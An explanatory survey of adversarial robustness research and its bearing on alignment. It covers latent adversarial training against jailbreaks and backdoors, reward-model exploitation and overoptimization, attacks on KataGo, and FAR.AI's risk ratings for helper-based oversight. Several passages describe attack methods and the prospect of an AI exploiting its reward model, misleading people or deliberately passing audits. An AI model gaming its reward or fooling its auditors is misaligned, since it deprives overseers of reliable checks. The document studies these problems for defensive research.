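Adversarial training is slow for text, because every attack needs a search over tokens. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations inside the model instead, where small continuous changes are possible again. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into its earlier layers f and its later layers g, and let the attacker change the output of f instead of the input x:

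minimise over θ: Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Researchers attack f(x) because one change there may stand for many prompts that all lead the model to the same internal state. But such a change may also produce a state that no prompt can reach, and training the model to resist it is then wasted effort.

Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, which aims at a particular harmful reply:

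1. Take a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful reply.
2. Use PGD to find changes to the activations at four layers, each within an l2 limit, that make the harmful reply more likely and the refusal less likely. Change only the activations that belong to the request.
3. Hold those changes fixed and update the weights so that the model refuses in spite of them.
4. Also train on harmless conversations, or penalise departures from the original model's answers to them.

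They compared the result on Llama-3-8B with refusal training, which uses the same pairs of replies without any attack:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks on embeddings and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, reply with a harmful opening | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success rate, GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Success rate, prompts rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
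| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

GCG and prompt rewriting both search for bad inputs, so this method has passed a harder test than the methods for steering fine-tuning. Refusal training alone made the model easier to fool with rewritten prompts. The method in the last column combines two kinds of attack, so the table doesn't show how much the attacks on activations contributed. This combined method needed nine times the computation of refusal training, but on Llama-2 it needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a method that trains on GCG attacks. The researchers could still jailbreak the new Llama-3 model by hand, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

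They also tried to remove backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that a secret trigger phrase switches on. They trained five models with planted backdoors, without using the real triggers. A judge then scored the models' replies to prompts with the trigger, giving safer replies higher scores. On one model, ordinary preference training raised the score from −12.9 to −8.7, while preference training that included attacks on the activations raised it to 2.7. Training with these attacks succeeded to some degree on all five models.

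Casper and colleagues had more mixed results with the untargeted version. For text generation, it removed planted triggers better than attacks on embeddings did with one training dataset, and worse with another. In some runs, training without the trigger made the model respond to it more strongly. The outcome also depended on which layer they attacked, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the change.

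A model may also retain knowledge that training appeared to remove. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods to try to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking from models, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of the removed material. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance, or 59.9% when the removal method included attacks on the models' activations.

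### Safety data in pre-training

If later stages mostly cover up what pre-training taught, developers could change pre-training. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the whole training corpus as the experiences of a single narrator, ordered from simple to complex, with the desired values present from the first token. They expect this would make skills and values harder to separate. Existing language models would have to do the rewriting. The paper is an opinion piece and includes no experiments.

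Some evidence supports narrower versions. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues automatically scored the pre-training text and marked each passage as acceptable or not, then asked the trained model for acceptable text. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, including under prompts chosen to provoke it, though the models were very small by current standards. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini and colleagues, 2025) filters and rewrites harmful text and adds examples of refusal. It reports that attack success on standard safety benchmarks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, but a benchmark's fixed prompts are a weaker test than searching for new attacks on the finished model.

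O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested resistance to retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text about dangerous biology before pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models that had learned the material before receiving safety training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Filtering also suits facts, such as a recipe, better than conduct, because a model that never reads about deception may also be worse at recognising it.

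### The cost of robustness in larger models

Larger models might be easier or harder to defend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) examines one version of this question using existing data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models. The classifiers had 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and their main task was to detect spam. In each round, they used GCG to attack 200 training examples, then trained the classifier on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples.

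Canale counted the computation each classifier needed, including the attacks, before GCG's success rate fell to 10% and stayed there at the next checkpoint. It grew roughly as

N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much computation to defend. Pre-training computation grows in proportion to N in this family, so the defence's share of it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponents were between 0.35 and 0.49.

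But none of the classifiers reached the target when they trained on a weaker attack that tries random tokens. GCG's success rate stayed at 15% or higher on every task, no matter how much computation the experiment used. Similarly, image classifiers trained on one-step attacks can still be vulnerable to PGD.

The exponent may also be too low. The smallest classifier trained for 60 rounds against an attack that slowly grew stronger, while the largest trained for five, which probably inflated the computation measured for small models. Among the four smallest, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. Spam detection also has definite labels, unlike the norms a chatbot should follow, and the target assumes a fixed attack. By Canale's account, Howe and colleagues found that attackers gain more from extra computation than adversarial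 training does.

In a separate experiment, Canale planted a backdoor in five sizes of Qwen2.5, a newer family of language models. When the safety examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples removed it at only one size. This fits the results with random tokens, where the training examples also had to contain something close to the real attack.

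### The robustness of deployed models

The best public evidence on deployed models comes from governments that get access to them before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. For requests about biological misuse, however, the time its experts needed to find one rose from about ten minutes for an earlier model to more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

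That is a large improvement in practice, but it doesn't show that training made the models themselves much more robust. Companies often put separate filters around a model, and the attackers in these tests face the whole system. The figures also describe the subjects that companies protect most, and they predate the models of 2026.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to notice an attack. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei et al., 2025) reports that, in earlier work, longer reasoning helped against many text jailbreaks but much less against altered images. The success rate of image attacks on OpenAI's o1-v fell only from 46% to 39% with the most reasoning tested.

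McDonald and colleagues suspected that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it still perceives the input correctly. They attacked three related models that read both images and text, using PGD to try to make each model output a particular sentence, and told each one to ignore any text in the picture. After 100 steps, this instruction had made the model without adversarial training easier to attack, lowering the attacker's loss from 6.4 to 2.9. It had made the model with the most adversarial training harder to attack, raising the loss from 13.5 to 21.2.

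They ran each attack only twice, and the three models differ in more than their robustness. They also took a model that already reasons at length and adversarially fine-tuned only the part that processes images. Longer reasoning had barely helped the original model, but it made the fine-tuned one significantly more robust.

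## What adversarial vulnerability means for alignment

Adversarial vulnerability can do harm even when nobody is attacking. Developers often train a language model using a second network that scores its replies. Training then moves the model towards replies that score highly, including those that the second network overrates.

### Optimisation against a learned judge

The second network is usually a reward model. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the reward model R learns to give the preferred reply the higher score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write its loss as

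−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred reply, y₂ the rejected one, and σ a function that turns the difference into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to maximise

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

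RLHF resembles an attack on an image classifier because the reward model stays fixed while the replies change to raise its score. RLHF has no perturbation budget, but the KL penalty has a similar effect.

Rare mistakes are enough to cause trouble. Suppose a reward model wildly overrates one reply in 10,000. A random reply will almost never be wildly overrated. But if developers sample 10,000 replies and keep the one with the highest score, the sample has a 63% chance of containing an overrated reply, and they would probably keep it.

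Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the comparisons. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was roughly

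d(a − b·d) when they kept the best of n samples

d(a − b·ln d) when they used reinforcement learning

with constants a and b fitted separately for each method and proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 with a gain of 2.5. By d = 10 the whole gain has gone, although the proxy's score has kept rising. Larger proxies allowed a higher peak.

### Adversarial training for reward models

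Bukharin and colleagues searched for a reward model's mistakes by training a separate policy to produce them. For each reply, this policy earned

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

where R₁ is the reward model under attack, R₂ is another reward model, and λ is usually above 1. The reply also had to score better with R₁ than an average ordinary reply. The search therefore favours replies that R₁ rates highly and R₂ rates poorly.

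Researchers attacked three leading reward models and had people compare the resulting replies with other replies. People disagreed with the reward model's preference in 100% of cases for the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for the 70-billion model and 79% for the 340-billion model. The standard errors imply only about 50 comparisons per model. The smallest model gave high scores to replies that just repeated the prompt, the mid-sized one to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and the largest to replies without punctuation.

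The researchers then added about 1,000 of these replies to the training comparisons, always as the rejected reply, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In a test with a gold reward model, the best score hardly rose, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole process used about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

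The attack can't find replies that both reward models overrate. This could be a serious gap, since networks trained on similar data often share weaknesses. However, Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks transferred little between the three models they tested.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one attack protects a reward model from others. In most of their attacks, a program edits a rejected reply for up to 512 steps until it outscores the preferred one. The last attack in the table instead inserts an unrelated sentence into a good reply and succeeds if the score rises at all. Their combined method trains on simple text changes, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and PGD changes to the embeddings, but not on the swaps suggested by a language model:

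| Attack | Success, ordinary reward model | Success, combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The plausible swaps still worked almost every time, but they needed an average of 83 edits, up from 49. PGD on the embeddings alone gave much less protection, and gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

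Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against both kinds of reward model. With the weaker KL penalty, another language model rated the policy trained against the robust reward model better in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy better in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The robust reward models also kept policies closer to their starting point. These gains are modest, and the language model used as the judge is also a learned model, so it may have weaknesses of its own.

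*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model without retraining it. A reward model computes its score as the dot product of its final activations and a vector of weights. The method uses a small set of matched good and reward-hacking replies to find directions in the activations associated with reward hacking, then removes the part of the weight vector that lies along them. This improved results for eight reward models on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. But a fixed set of pairs can't show how well an edited model would work while a policy is being optimized against it, which can expose new mistakes.

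### Which alignment schemes need a robust judge

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, extends the concern beyond RLHF. Many proposals for aligning a main AI system rely on a helper system to train or check it. FAR.AI rated how able the main system would be to exploit the helper, and how strongly training or its own goals would push it to do so:

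| Scheme | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate many cooperating copies of an earlier one | High | Low | Medium |
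| Tools that audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system has a strong incentive to exploit the helper when the helper's score is the training signal, because training then rewards the exploit. People can correct a reward model during training, but the main system may find new mistakes in it faster than people can fix them, or learn to mislead the people too. Imitation is less risky because the training target is a fixed set of demonstrations, but it is unlikely to take the system far beyond human performance.

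An audit is safer if its results never influence training. But developers who stop a run or change its settings after a bad audit are selecting for systems that pass. A system that understands its situation and has long-term goals might also try to pass the audit deliberately, though it would have few chances to practise.

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. FAR.AI also estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so later, and a 35% chance that they never would. A solution only had to make it impractical for anyone to exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. FAR.AI favoured research on alignment methods that still work when the helper has flaws.

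### Robustness in superhuman Go programs

Some people hope that networks will become robust as they become more capable. The board game Go is a good test of this because programs already play it far better than people, and each turn allows only a limited number of moves. Go also has no built-in conflict between accuracy and robustness, since a perfect player would beat every opponent.

Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo with a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. A person can easily stop this by capturing the inner group first, but KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.

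Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions based on the cyclic attack.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained it entirely on games against itself.

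They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. "Visits" measures how much the defended program searches before each move, and the last column compares the training computation of the two sides:

| Defence | Attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Special positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
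| Special positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained after the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary that had not seen earlier rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 467% figure is misleading because it includes the computation used to train the original adversary, which was the starting point for the new one. The extra training took less computation than training the transformer.

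Each defence made attacks harder. The adversary with the 81% win rate won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. Known attacks were easy to defend against. After KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 version, those attacks' win rates fell from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then found the larger cyclic attack, which won more than half its games against the updated program.

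Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defended program. The final program easily beat most earlier adversaries, but some cyclic attacks fooled it, and to people these look only slightly different from the ones that failed. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, describes a similar pattern across the field, in which defences counter particular attacks but usually offer little protection against others.

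Tseng and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the vision transformer and of a convolutional network trained for comparison. Vulnerability to cyclic attacks appeared early in training and showed no sign of declining. As the networks became stronger players, they lost more often to the original adversary. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, so the transformer may be slightly more robust at the same playing strength.

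This test used fixed adversaries trained to beat strong programs, so they may exploit habits that weaker checkpoints hadn't yet learned. An adversary trained against an early checkpoint might have beaten it another way. The result is good evidence that ordinary training doesn't remove the cyclic weakness, but weaker evidence that overall vulnerability grows with skill.

Changing the architecture didn't remove the weakness either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that trains only against itself rarely meets an opponent that would exploit its weaknesses. They cite a hybrid of the two architectures that was more robust to a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

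### Wrong concepts or rough edges

Some alignment researchers see adversarial examples as evidence that networks don't learn the concepts their designers intend. In their view, if faint noise can make a network classify a cat as a truck, the network has learned something that matches "cat" only on ordinary photographs. Others think the network has learned roughly the right concept but with irregular boundaries, which better training could smooth out.

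A simple task shows why the two views are hard to separate. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) trained networks to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. One type of network always has a boundary shaped like an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. After training on a million points, this network made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too long or too short, so parts of the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

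Suppose such a network works in 500 dimensions and computes the score

a₁x₁² + a₂x₂² + … + a₅₀₀x₅₀₀²

The network answers "inner" if the score is below 1. It is right everywhere only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. If half the weights are 1.2 and half are 0.4, all of them are outside this range. Yet a typical point on the inner sphere has its squared length split almost evenly between the two halves of its coordinates, so it scores about 0.8 and is classified correctly. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only when more than three-quarters of the squared length is in the half weighted 1.2, which happens for about one random point in 10¹⁷. But an attacker can reach such a point from a typical one by moving 0.26, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

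This network is broadly right in that its score grows with distance from the centre, but it is wrong about every direction, and no realistic random test would reveal that. For alignment, how we label this matters less than the fact that optimisation can find the errors. A reward model with errors this rare could pass every test on ordinary replies, and a policy trained against it could still learn to exploit them.

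The evidence from image classifiers supports both views. Adversarial training smooths the boundary, and some attacks on the most robust CIFAR-10 network succeed only by changing what people see in the image. Scale may help too. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its network classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time when the two conflicted, compared with 96% for people. But robust networks still fail on unfamiliar attacks and often disagree with people about unusual images. The Go programs also kept failing on variants of a shape that beginners can learn to handle, which looks more like a missing concept than a rough boundary.

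### Human susceptibility

People also seem to be slightly sensitive to adversarial changes, so a network's sensitivity to them may not be a sign that it lacks human concepts. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose, more often than chance, the version that had been altered to look more like a cat to a network, even when no brightness value had changed by more than two steps out of 255.

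The effect in people is a weak bias in a forced choice, whereas the same kind of change can make an ordinary network confidently wrong. The bias suggests that some of the patterns attackers exploit also carry meaning for people, which is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive features. It doesn't explain why networks give those patterns so much weight.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found stronger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Small image changes designed to fool ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers, but changes of the same size designed with adversarially trained networks often altered those answers. Adversarial training had therefore brought the networks' weaknesses closer to human ones. This favours the view that training can repair a flawed concept, at least for images.

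When a reward model judges plans, there is no perturbation budget within which an altered plan is sure to keep its original label, so people would have to label the altered plans themselves. That is slow, and human judgement is an imperfect standard because a strong enough search may find plans that fool people too.

### Robustness without alignment

A robust network can still have the wrong goal. For example, a reward model that only counts words is robust, since small edits barely change its score and no attacker can make it miscount. But a policy trained against it would learn to pad its answers. Making the reward model more robust would not help, because it already counts words reliably and word count is the wrong thing to measure.

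A system with good goals may still be easy to fool. FAR.AI considers this less dangerous than flaws in the systems that developers use to shape or check others, especially if the system with good goals could repair itself. Robustness matters most in those helper systems.

Removing every failure that testers find doesn't show that none remain. If 3,000 random tests reveal no failures, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. But even one failure in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures in ten million conversations, and the estimate applies only to inputs like those tested. A system might misbehave only in a situation that testers can't create, such as after an event that hasn't happened yet.

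Hubinger (2019) proposed a response in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on work by Paul Christiano. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input that makes the model fail. The relaxed version needs only a description of one:

1. An adversary proposes a description of a kind of situation, called a pseudo-input.
2. An overseer estimates how likely the situation is to occur in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does.
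3. Training penalises the model in proportion to the product of the two probabilities.

Suppose a model would misbehave only if it saw the prime factors of a particular huge number. Nobody knows the factors, so nobody can write that input, but an adversary can still describe it. If the overseer can tell from the model's internals that such an input would trigger bad behaviour, training can remove the behaviour in advance.

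The method works only if the overseer understands the model well enough to predict its behaviour without running it on the input. The overseer's estimates also become a training signal, so the model may learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe. Latent adversarial training is a practical approximation that alters the model's activations instead of using descriptions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda

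*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats training dynamics and worst-case robustness as connected problems. Its section on training dynamics calls for a theory that predicts the outcome of a training run early enough to change it. Such a theory would identify a few measurable quantities that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and the choices of data order, starting weights or learning rate that lead to each. The agenda also asks whether one intervention at a critical moment is enough, or whether developers must correct the run throughout.

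Several of its questions are about factors that may affect adversarial vulnerability, including small batches, batch normalisation, massive activations and critical periods. Another is whether researchers could work backwards from desired properties to the training data that would produce them. Patterning is a small-scale attempt to do this.

On worst-case robustness, AISI wants versions of relaxed and latent adversarial training that reliably remove backdoors or resist jailbreaks held back from training. It also asks for mathematical limits on harm:

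- Given an attacker's power, how severe could the resulting failure be?
- After developers discover a harmful input, how much extra data or change to the weights would provably rule it out?
- If a training method guarantees honesty in all but a small fraction of cases, how can developers limit what the system does in the rest?

Another question is whether two reward models trained on different features begin to disagree just before a policy starts exploiting one of them. In a test by Bukharin and colleagues with a gold reward model, disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary replies (−0.05). For replies from their attacking policy, the correlation was −0.70, so high disagreement usually meant low quality. However, they had trained that policy to make the reward models disagree, and an ordinary policy might instead find mistakes that both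 share.
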